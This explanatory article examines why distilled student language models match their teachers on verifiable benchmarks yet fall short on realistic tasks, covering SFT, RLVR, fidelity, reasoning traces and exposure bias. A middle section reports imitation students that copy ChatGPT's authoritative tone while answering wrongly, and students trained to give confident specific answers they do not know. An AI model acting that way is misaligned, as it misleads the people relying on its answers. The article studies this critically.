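# Why a student model can match its teacher on verifiable benchmarks yet fall behind on broader realistic tasks

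## Teachers, students and the gap to be explained

Distillation means training one machine learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of language models use it to make small, cheap models from large ones, to merge several specialised models into one, and sometimes to catch up with a competitor's stronger system. The student often does very well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, especially those where a program can mark each answer right or wrong. But it may fall well short of its teacher on longer, less tidy work, such as drafting a report from a folder of documents or changing a large codebase in a way its maintainers would accept. This gap has several possible explanations, and how far the benchmark score can be trusted depends on which of them apply.

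### How a language model is trained

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Picking one, appending it and repeating the process produces a whole response. Pre-training sets these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token across a vast body of text from the web, books and code. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens, or more. Most of a model's knowledge and fluency comes from this stage.

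Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Post-training covers everything developers do after pre-training to make a model answer questions in this way and, increasingly, to make it better at hard problems.

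Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest kind of post-training. Developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to predict each response token by token. At each position, the training procedure gives the model the prompt and the example response so far, then adjusts the model to raise the probability it assigns to the next token in the example. Training minimises the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a token adds a lot to the sum if its probability is tiny and almost nothing if its probability is near one. The sum doesn't take into account whether the response is correct, so SFT trains the model on a fluent wrong solution just as strongly as on a right one, unless someone has filtered out the wrong solution beforehand.

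Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example responses. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer or runs tests on the code, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li et al., 2026) describes a widely used version in which each attempt scores 1 or 0. An attempt's weight in training is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, including tokens that didn't affect the outcome. Lambert names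 generalisation to other tasks as the main challenge for RLVR.

### Two meanings of distillation

The technical meaning of distillation goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Working with image and speech classifiers, they wanted to transfer what a large model (or a group of models) had learned to one small enough to deploy. They saw that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers contain information. For a picture of a BMW, a classifier might give "garbage truck" a small probability, but one many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". The label "BMW" omits this information. A student that learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues call soft targets, can learn to generalise as the teacher does.

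A practical difficulty is that a confident teacher gives the wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the "temperature". A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Take invented scores of 10 for the BMW, 4 for the truck and 0 for the carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they are about 70%, 21% and 9%, and the student has a visible ordering to learn from. The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to T = 1 afterwards.

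A language model is a kind of classifier, with one class for each possible next token, so the same method applies. At each position, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. But people now mostly use "distillation" more loosely, to mean training a weaker model on text that a stronger one wrote. Lambert's *Lecture 7* shows how the loose sense follows from the technical one. Matching the teacher over whole responses would mean weighting every possible sequence of tokens by the teacher's probability for it, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. The practical shortcut is to replace the whole distribution with a single response from the teacher. The loss then reduces to the student's negative log-probability of that response, which is the SFT loss, so distillation in the loose sense is SFT on examples written by a model.

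The shortcut discards the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave one token a probability of 60% and another 35%, the text records only the token that was chosen, and a student would need many responses to the same prompt to learn those probabilities. Developers often have no choice. The Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies selling access to their models through an interface do not expose the information that probability matching requires. Some also hide the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, which a developer training a student on hard problems would most want.

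Both forms described so far are off-policy, meaning the teacher writes the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes it and the teacher scores each token. Acikgoz and colleagues compare SFT, on-policy distillation and RLVR by who writes the training text and how dense the feedback is. The older probability-matching form can be classified in the same way.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the student learns from |
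|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's responses | Teacher | The teacher's chosen token at each position |
| Off-policy distillation on probabilities | Teacher | The teacher's probabilities for all tokens at each position |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's score for each token |
| RLVR | Student | One pass or fail for the whole attempt |

A teacher is stronger than its student at something, but it need not be larger. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a recipe that many leading developers have converged on. They take copies of one base model, train each further in a single domain with reinforcement learning, and then distil the copies into one student of the same size. A student having fewer parameters than its teacher therefore cannot fully explain every gap between them.

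### Verifiable tasks and realistic tasks

A verifiable task is one whose result a program can mark right or wrong. In *Good Benchmarks*, a guide to writing tasks for AI agents, Bercovich (2026) says the marking program should almost never miss an error or reject a correct solution. A task such as "Make this game more fun" fails that strict standard. A realistic task is work as people need it done. The two categories overlap, since plenty of paid programming comes with tests, and Bercovich wants benchmark tasks to be both. Still, a typical maths or coding benchmark differs from typical work in several ways that tend to occur together.

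One difference is how long the tasks take. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Its tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the longest take weeks. A competition maths problem takes minutes or perhaps an hour.

Benchmarks also specify their tasks more fully. Bercovich's rule of thumb is that two experts who read the description should write marking programs that agree on which solutions pass. He counts a missing detail as a defect, since a task that is hard only because a hint is missing measures the wrong thing. That is sound advice for people writing benchmarks, but clients and managers often leave out details, and working out what they want is a large part of many jobs. Even GDPval supplies the full context in its prompts, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life finding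 the context often takes effort.

Feedback during the work differs too. Someone who has solved an equation can check the answer by substituting it back in, while someone restructuring a database may not learn of a mistake until it has done damage. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) list 16 "messiness factors" they expected to make real work harder for AI agents than benchmark tasks. These include having no way to check an answer midway, irreversible mistakes, and effects that are hard to trace to one's own actions. By their count, writing a good research paper would involve between 9 and 15 of the factors, compared with an average of 3.2 for the benchmark tasks they rated.

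Realistic tasks are also judged on more qualities. A maths answer is right or wrong, but METR's *Research Update* (2025) lists five things a reviewer looks at in a change to a shared codebase: whether the core function works, whether the change has adequate tests of its own, its documentation, its formatting, and the general quality of the code. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A program can run tests on the core function, but it is hard to write a test for good documentation. GDPval's expert graders likewise weigh structure, style and relevance along with correctness.

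Unlike the other four, familiarity depends on the student as well as the task. A benchmark of competition problems is familiar to a student that trained on thousands of them and unfamiliar to one that trained on customer emails. A difference between the training tasks and the test tasks is usually called distribution shift.

Realistic tasks are longer, vaguer and less familiar than benchmark tasks all at once, so a student's lower score on them is not enough to determine which difference is responsible.

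### Measuring the gap

The measure that makes two tests comparable is the recovery ratio, the share of the original gap to the teacher that training closed:

recovery ratio = (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Acikgoz and colleagues call the same quantity distillation effectiveness. It is 0% if training left the student's score on that test unchanged, 100% if the student matches its teacher, and negative if the student got worse.

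An invented example shows the pattern. On a maths benchmark, a student scores 40 before training and 78 after, and its teacher scores 80. The student has closed 38 points of a 40-point gap, a recovery ratio of 95%. On a set of realistic tasks, the same student scores 20 before and 32 after, and the teacher scores 60, so the student has closed 12 points of a 40-point gap, or 30%. Training helped on both tests, but someone who looked only at the maths scores would think the two models were nearly equal, although the student is 28 points behind on the realistic tasks.

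*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) points out that the ratio becomes unstable when the teacher and the untrained student have similar scores. If the student starts at 58 and the teacher scores 60, one point of noise in the student's final score moves the ratio by 50 percentage points. It is therefore safer to report the raw scores alongside the ratio. The ratio can also exceed 100%, because a student can outscore its teacher.

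Researchers often find this kind of gap, but not always. In *Ask to Distill*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report recovery ratios that vary widely between pairs of models, with some students nearly matching their teachers. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes teachers whose abilities carry over to kinds of task absent from the training questions, most reliably when teacher and student share a base model. A good explanation has to account for the small gaps as well as the large ones.

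### Four possible explanations

The student may never have learned the wider capability. A teacher's text shows the steps of a solution and the final answer, and a student might reproduce enough of that pattern to solve benchmark problems without learning whatever lets the teacher complete long tasks. If this happened to the invented student, neither a better prompt nor extra attempts would raise its score of 32 by much.

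The student may instead have learned the capability only for the kind of task in its training data. For example, a model can learn to check its work on equations but not do so on a spreadsheet. If so, the student's scores would fall as tasks became less like the training examples, and training on a wider range of tasks should raise them again.

A third possibility is that training damaged or hid abilities that the student already had. The invented student's realistic score rose from 20 to 32, so any loss must be partial, with gains in some abilities outweighing losses in others. Damage and hiding are hard to tell apart from a score alone, but they differ in practice because elicitation, which means prompting or a little further training, can bring back a hidden ability with fairly little effort. METR (2026) makes a similar point about coding agents whose work passes a benchmark's tests but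 would not satisfy a project's maintainers. It cautions that the shortfall need not reflect a limit on capability and that better prompting might remove much of it. Lambert's related "elicitation theory" holds that post-training in general draws out abilities the base model already has, and so is limited by that model, though he leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning also teaches new abilities.

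Finally, the two models may never have been equally good at maths, and the benchmark could not show the difference. Its problems may have been too easy to separate a good model from a better one, or the student's training data may have contained close copies of them. The 95% would then be misleading and the 30% roughly right, and a new, harder maths test should show a gap even though the kind of task is the same.

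More than one of these can be true of the same student. Some of the 28 missing points might reflect an ability the student never acquired, and others an ability that a better prompt would recover. Its maths score might also be a few points too high.

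## What a student learns from its teacher's answers

In early 2023, developers began fine-tuning openly available models on text from ChatGPT, and several announced that their models came close to matching it. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own students. Their experiment separates a student's style from its capability more cleanly than most later work does. The scores don't show what a student can reach today, because those students are now obsolete and learned from finished answers without reasoning traces.

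### Style and capability

The students were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. The training text was mostly ChatGPT conversations people had shared online: about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. Gudibande and colleagues call this broad-coverage imitation because the text covered all sorts of requests. They varied the imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

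About 70 crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and judged roughly 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good. Gudibande and colleagues also gave the students three tests with known answers: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects; HumanEval, a set of short programming problems; and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. But on all three, students trained on the shared conversations did no better than the same models before that training, and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations didn't help.

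The student models had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. Gudibande and colleagues compared each student's answer with a ChatGPT answer to the same prompt, and used the similarity between two ChatGPT answers to that prompt as a rough upper limit.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA before imitation | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
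| Gives a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, ChatGPT and the student answered a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE (both are reinforcement learning algorithms). Each wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the student's was wrong throughout but sounded just as confident. A crowdworker who didn't know the subject could have judged the answers only by their tone and layout. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowdworkers' ratings.

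Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better than imitating it broadly. Gudibande and colleagues took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar ones. On the Natural Questions test, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before any imitation, 15 after broad imitation and 27 after training on the 6,000 pairs. ChatGPT scored 31, so the recovery ratio was 64% for targeted training and −45% for broad training. The smaller LLaMA went from 17 to 10 with broad imitation and to 22 with targeted imitation, for a targeted recovery ratio of 36%. Gudibande and colleagues describe the targeted students as quickly approaching ChatGPT's accuracy, which is fair for the larger model but overstates the smaller one's result.

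It is less clear what the 6,000 pairs taught. They can have contained only a few of the facts in the test. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match with a short reference answer, and the prompts in this comparison included no examples of the expected form. A student that has learned to reply in conversational paragraphs may lose marks on questions it could answer, while one that has learned to reply with a bare name or date will gain some. Format may therefore explain part of the fall from 20 to 15 and part of the rise to 27. Gudibande and colleagues similarly attribute the falls to a mismatch between conversational training text and the tests. They regard fine-tuning as a light way of training a model to extract what it already knows, which would mean that even the rise to 27 came largely from knowledge the student already had.

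This view leads to their main conclusion that the gap to ChatGPT came from pre-training. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model and hardly at all with the amount of imitation data. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA, and imitation data about a thousandth the size of the pre-training text could not make up the difference. They recommend building better base models, and they expect imitation to work well between models with equally good bases.

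They also credit John Schulman and others with the warning that imitating a better-informed teacher can do harm. Suppose the teacher's answer gives the year of an obscure treaty, and the student doesn't know that year. SFT still makes the student more likely to produce it. Over many such examples, the student may learn to give confident, specific answers to questions like this one, whether or not it knows the answer.

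These results do not rule out better imitation. Gudibande and colleagues note that they collected data with simple methods, and that a developer could also use the teacher to score the student's answers. In hindsight, the data was also limited because finished answers contain little of the work that produced them, so the students had few examples of that work to learn from.

### Fidelity

Even when a student becomes more accurate, it may not reach its answers the way its teacher does. Fidelity is how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, and a student can be as accurate as its teacher and still have low fidelity. Suppose teacher and student each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. They agree on all 100 if they give the same wrong answers to the same 20 questions, but on only 60 if they have no missed questions in common.

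*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton and colleagues, 2021) challenged the assumption that a student's accuracy and its fidelity to the teacher rise together. Hinton's account of distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, might lead one to expect this. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, summarise the 2021 finding by saying that students often struggle to mimic their teachers because of limits in the optimisation and the training data. They add that most work of this kind concerned image models, and they studied language models in a similar way.

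Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 and LLaMA 3 students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using larger models from the same families as teachers. They tested the students on 19 tasks covering arithmetic word problems, commonsense questions and following instructions. They compared ordinary SFT on a dataset with three kinds of distillation, one of which trains the student partly on its own attempts. Distillation helped the smallest students most. In maths, it improved on SFT by 10.4% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen but by only 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

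Ramesh and colleagues measured fidelity by comparing the student's written reasoning with the teacher's using BLEU, a score originally developed for machine translation that counts overlapping runs of words. Distillation produced higher fidelity than SFT. But across the six maths tests, the correlation between fidelity and student performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.01, and none of the correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that distillation can pass on the teacher's effectiveness at a task without its reasoning strategy.

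In a further experiment, Ramesh and colleagues added random noise to the teacher's raw scores before distillation. With a little noise, a 1.5-billion-parameter student of a 3-billion-parameter teacher lost 3.6% in maths. With five times as much noise, a 0.5-billion-parameter student of the same teacher fell from 55.9 to 5.9. So the students depended on the teacher, but they could learn from a fairly rough version of its scores.

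The measurement doesn't fully support the claim about reasoning strategy, though, because BLEU compares only wording. One model might work out 12 × 15 as 120 + 60 and another as 150 + 30, and their solutions would score as dissimilar even though both methods are sound. A solution that copied the teacher's text but got one number wrong would score as very similar. Ramesh and colleagues also tried a measure based on similarity of meaning, which ranked students almost identically, but it doesn't check the logic either. They established only that a student can gain accuracy without writing out its working as the teacher would. They also capped the length at 256 tokens, much shorter than the traces that developers now use.

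Low fidelity matters here because there are many ways to solve a familiar problem correctly. A student that has learned a different way from its teacher can match the teacher's benchmark score yet behave differently on other tasks, where it might do better or worse. Equal benchmark scores are therefore no reason to expect equal performance on those tasks.

### What reasoning traces added

A reasoning trace contains much more of the teacher's method than a finished answer does. It may include a first attempt, a failed check, a return to an earlier step and a second attempt. The training objective is still the SFT loss, but to predict these traces well, the student has to predict when the teacher backtracks and how it checks its work. The student can then produce those steps on new problems.

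The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the method in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 alongside smaller Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Guha, Marten and colleagues then set out to build an open recipe for such students in *OpenThoughts* (2025). According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), their OpenThinker3-7B was trained by SFT alone on 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 were maths, 250,000 code and 100,000 science. This dataset is more than ten times as large as the one Gudibande and colleagues had, but it covers a far narrower range of subjects.

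OpenThinker3-7B and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student are strong for their size at competition maths, but they can fail almost completely on other work. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares models, including these two, on nine benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks test a model as an agent, which issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The tasks include fixing bugs in real code repositories and working in a terminal. OpenThinker3-7B averaged 0.6 out of 100 and DeepSeek's student averaged 0.5.

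Size alone does not explain these scores. In the same comparison, two models of about 8 billion parameters built for agent work did better: OpenThinker-Agent-v1 averaged 16.4 and Nemotron-Terminal-8B averaged 26.0. SWE-agent-LM-7B, a software engineering model, scored 15.3 and 16.2 on two versions of SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports, but no more than 3.1 on any of the other seven benchmarks. Each model did best on the kind of work its training covered, which resembles the contrast Gudibande and colleagues found between broad and targeted imitation.

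But an average of 0.6 is hard to interpret, because a student can fail nearly everything for different reasons. A student that can't plan a bug fix would get that score, and so would one that can plan the fix but never writes a command in the form the test expects. The first has a large deficit, while the second might improve a good deal after a little training on the format.

It is also unclear whether long traces teach anything beyond a new style. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) examined which tokens changed rank most in a student's predictions after fine-tuning on long traces. Most were words such as "wait", "But" and "Let", which Li and colleagues classify as speaking style. This resembles the lists and summaries of 2023, but the comparison isn't exact, because "wait" often introduces a check in a trace, and a student that writes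 it more often may also check more often. Counting tokens doesn't show whether those checks find any errors.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that in OpenThoughts experiments, filtering the teacher's answers for correctness helped students with 32 billion parameters but hurt students with 7 billion. A small student may learn from the form of the working even when the result is wrong. Alternatively, the filter may remove attempts at hard problems that the small student needed to see. Under either explanation, the training text had value beyond its correct final answers.

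OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports the most direct comparison of traces with something less detailed. The teacher was a GPT-6 Astra-class model working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the teacher's full reasoning traces and the other on the summaries that OpenAI shows to users. Both then went through a light round of reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The tests were SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives these scores, in percent, for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 weighted tokens.

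| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on full traces did better in all four comparisons. OpenAI concludes that training on many traces can give a student skills that apply beyond the tasks the traces came from. The tests somewhat support this, because the teacher's tasks were defensive and ExploitBench measures offensive skill. A difference in style seems unlikely to add ten points on such a test.

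The student trained on summaries rose from 1.5 to 30.6 on SEC-bench Pro after only light reinforcement learning, a bigger gain than the student trained on traces made. An ability that appears so quickly was probably within reach already, either in the starting model or from the summaries. In that case, 1.5 was a poor measure of what the student could do. Much of the traces' early advantage on that test may have come from drawing out an existing ability rather than teaching a new one. On ExploitBench, however, the traces' advantage grew from 6.4 points to 9.8.

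The advantage also depended on how much the students could write. After reinforcement learning, with a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 on ExploitBench and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6. A plausible explanation is that full traces teach a student to work at length, so it runs out of tokens when the budget is small. Comparisons between a student and its teacher would therefore benefit from scores at more than one budget. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training procedures, which seems necessary before anyone relies on the exact figures. The experiment compares two students, so it measures what full traces add over summaries but doesn't measure how close either student came to its teacher.

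### How much a small student can take in

More detailed teaching helps only if the student can use it. Li and colleagues argue that small students often can't, an effect they call the "small model learnability gap". They fine-tuned ten students from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on solutions to 7,500 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. They compared training on long traces with training on short ones, and learning from a large teacher with learning from a small one. The scores below are the Qwen students' averages over five maths benchmarks.

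| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. The Llama students followed the same pattern. The evidence on teacher size is weaker. Only the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen and the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored more than a point lower with the larger teacher, and both 3-billion-parameter students scored slightly higher with it. Some differences also depend on very few questions. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored 3.1 points higher with short traces than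 with long ones, but 1.3 of those points come from two of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition.

Ramesh and colleagues saw something similar when the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen learned more from a 7-billion-parameter teacher than from one twice that size. Li and colleagues suggest that small students learn best from text that resembles what they would write themselves. On that explanation, how well the two models match matters as well as their sizes. An unfamiliar reasoning style can hurt larger students too.

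Li and colleagues compared students with one another after distillation but did not report how each had scored beforehand. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reused their code and data and added that baseline. In most cases distillation had made the students worse at maths, so the recovery ratio was negative, and comparing kinds of trace meant comparing how much each had harmed the students. They think this probably happened because the students already had strong maths skills from pre-training and earlier fine-tuning, and training on the teacher's solutions overwrote some of them.

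As a remedy, Li and colleagues had also proposed mixing long and short traces in a ratio of one to four. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen averaged 45.9 when trained on this mix, compared with 43.4 when trained on short traces alone. Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute most of the apparent benefit to a difference in training settings, because the mixed runs made fewer updates to the student and so did less harm.

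To find tasks on which distillation would be worth doing, they took the 23 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard and kept the 15 on which teachers outscored students by more than 30 percentage points on average. For each teacher, they used every problem it had solved. Li and colleagues had used only problems that both teachers solved, which is a fair way to isolate the quality of the explanations but removes one of a strong teacher's advantages.

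On these tasks, distillation usually helped, and the learnability gap was less consistent. When Kajitsuka and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, distillation worked on 11 of the 15 tasks, and on eight of those the smallest students still tended to do better with the smaller teacher. When they compared short traces with long ones, distillation worked on ten tasks, and a gap appeared on only two. Where one teacher was much better than the other at the task, its students did as well as the other teacher's students or better at every size. Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute this to the better teacher supplying proportionally more examples, since it had solved 1.3 to 1.9 times as many problems.

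Their results come from single training runs, with about 100 test questions per task. At a score of 50%, sampling error alone would be about five points either way, so the count of eight tasks out of 11 could easily have been somewhat different. Still, the results change what one can conclude from Li and colleagues. A small student's difficulty with long traces seems to depend heavily on the task, and it was clearest in a setting where distillation was doing harm anyway. The finding that small students have difficulty learning from very strong teachers has held up better, though training on more problems can outweigh that difficulty.

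Other researchers have looked for a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's error from quantities such as its size and the amount of training text. For distillation, the formula also includes the teacher's strength. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, study general-purpose distillation, in which the student learns to predict all kinds of text. Kajitsuka and colleagues object that the students in that work start out as pruned copies of the teacher, whereas in practice the teacher and student are usually pre-trained separately.

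A more basic difficulty in applying such laws to realistic work is that they usually predict average error across all tokens, and very few tokens depend on any one rare fact. Two students with nearly the same average error could therefore differ a lot in what they know.

### Knowledge that a benchmark problem does not need

Missing knowledge could account for part of the gap even if a student had learned its teacher's reasoning perfectly. A competition maths problem gives all the details the solver needs, apart from general knowledge such as algebra and some well-known theorems. Similarly, a typical coding problem describes the input and the required output, and relies on a popular programming language. This general knowledge appears many thousands of times in pre-training text, so even a small model is likely to have it.

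Realistic work draws on much rarer facts. An accountant may need to know how one country treats a particular kind of lease, and a programmer may need to know that a library changed its behaviour between two versions. Such a fact might appear in only a handful of documents, and a small model has less room to store it. Reasoning often can't supply it either. A student can sometimes derive a formula it has forgotten, but it can't derive the date a regulation took effect.

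Distillation does little to fill these gaps in knowledge. A habit such as checking an answer recurs in thousands of traces, and each occurrence strengthens it. A rare fact might appear in only one trace or in none, and learning it doesn't teach the student other rare facts. A million maths traces could therefore bring a student close to its teacher on maths without improving its knowledge of tax law or old software. A search tool would fill some of the gaps, provided the student knew enough to recognise when to search.

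Only parts of this argument have been measured. Gudibande and colleagues tested factual recall on Natural Questions, where the two LLaMA base models scored 17 and 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation training did not bring the students closer to ChatGPT. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in maths, had a smaller learnability gap than the general model of the same size. They conjecture that small students lack domain knowledge. But the maths model had also had more practice at mathematical reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of practice.

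None of these experiments varies how much stored knowledge a task requires while holding the reasoning constant. An experiment could do this by giving teacher and student the same realistic tasks twice, the second time with a sheet of every specialised fact needed. If the student's deficit shrank from 28 points to 10 with the sheet, missing knowledge would account for 18 of those points.

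## How small errors grow over long tasks

A student can know everything a task requires and still fail because it makes a mistake partway through and doesn't recover. This is much more likely in a task with several hundred steps than in a short benchmark problem, and SFT on a teacher's responses does little to prepare the student to recover.

### Exposure bias

During SFT, the student predicts each token from the teacher's text. Even if it favours a wrong fifth token, it predicts the sixth from the teacher's first five. When the student works on its own, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes, which it hasn't practised. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, or covariate shift in work on robots and agents.

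*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training a student on its teacher's outputs to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but they are played from positions a novice rarely reaches.

Reasoning traces reduce the problem somewhat because they include the teacher's false starts and corrections. But a weaker student makes different mistakes. If it often misreads a certain error message that the teacher never misreads, the traces contain no examples of noticing that mistake later and undoing it.

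Agents have a further difficulty, because their mistakes change the files they are working on as well as the text they continue from. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) compared student and expert models on fixing software bugs, where an attempt can take up to 80 turns. The students' situations drifted further from the experts' as an attempt went on. In one attempt, a student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The attempt was still recoverable, because a stronger model that took over with the same history found the bug, wrote a fix and tested it.

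### How fast errors can grow, and the DAgger remedy

Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on the damage in 2010, for learners that imitate an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as follows. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the student departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches. Then

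student's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

The chance of at least one departure over T steps is at most Tε. After a departure, the student may be in situations unlike any it trained on, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1, for a total of up to T. Multiplying the two shows that the expected extra cost is at most T²ε. With ε at 0.1%, this bound is 0.4 over 20 steps and 40 over 200, so it grows a hundredfold when the task is ten times as long.

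Errors do compound this badly in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. By their formula, a learner that errs 1% of the time when the previous item is correct makes about 29 mistakes over 100 items, rather than the one you might expect. But the theorem gives only an upper limit. A student that usually recovers within a few steps will do far better, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a language model recovers.

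Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The student first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation the student reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The student retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Over several rounds, the training data grows to include the situations that the student's mistakes lead to. The bound on the extra cost becomes roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate on those situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u at 3 and ε at 0.1%, the extra cost over 200 steps is at most about 0.6.

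This guarantee depends on several conditions. The expert must be able to label any situation the student gets into, and the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. The learning method must be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. That policy must also be good, since a student too small to match the expert on the collected situations will have a large ε however long it trains. Finally, mistakes must be recoverable, because if one wrong command deletes the only copy of a database, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

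A teacher that is a language model can easily meet the first condition, because it can continue any partial attempt. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tried this on software bugs. They chose at random whether the student or the teacher acted on each turn, and reduced the teacher's share as training went on. On every turn, the teacher also supplied the action it would have taken, and the student learned from those actions by SFT. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench bug reports, a student with 4 billion parameters resolved 27.3% and one with 8 billion resolved 29.8%. The best alternative, on-policy distillation, scored 3.9 and 3.6 points lower, respectively.

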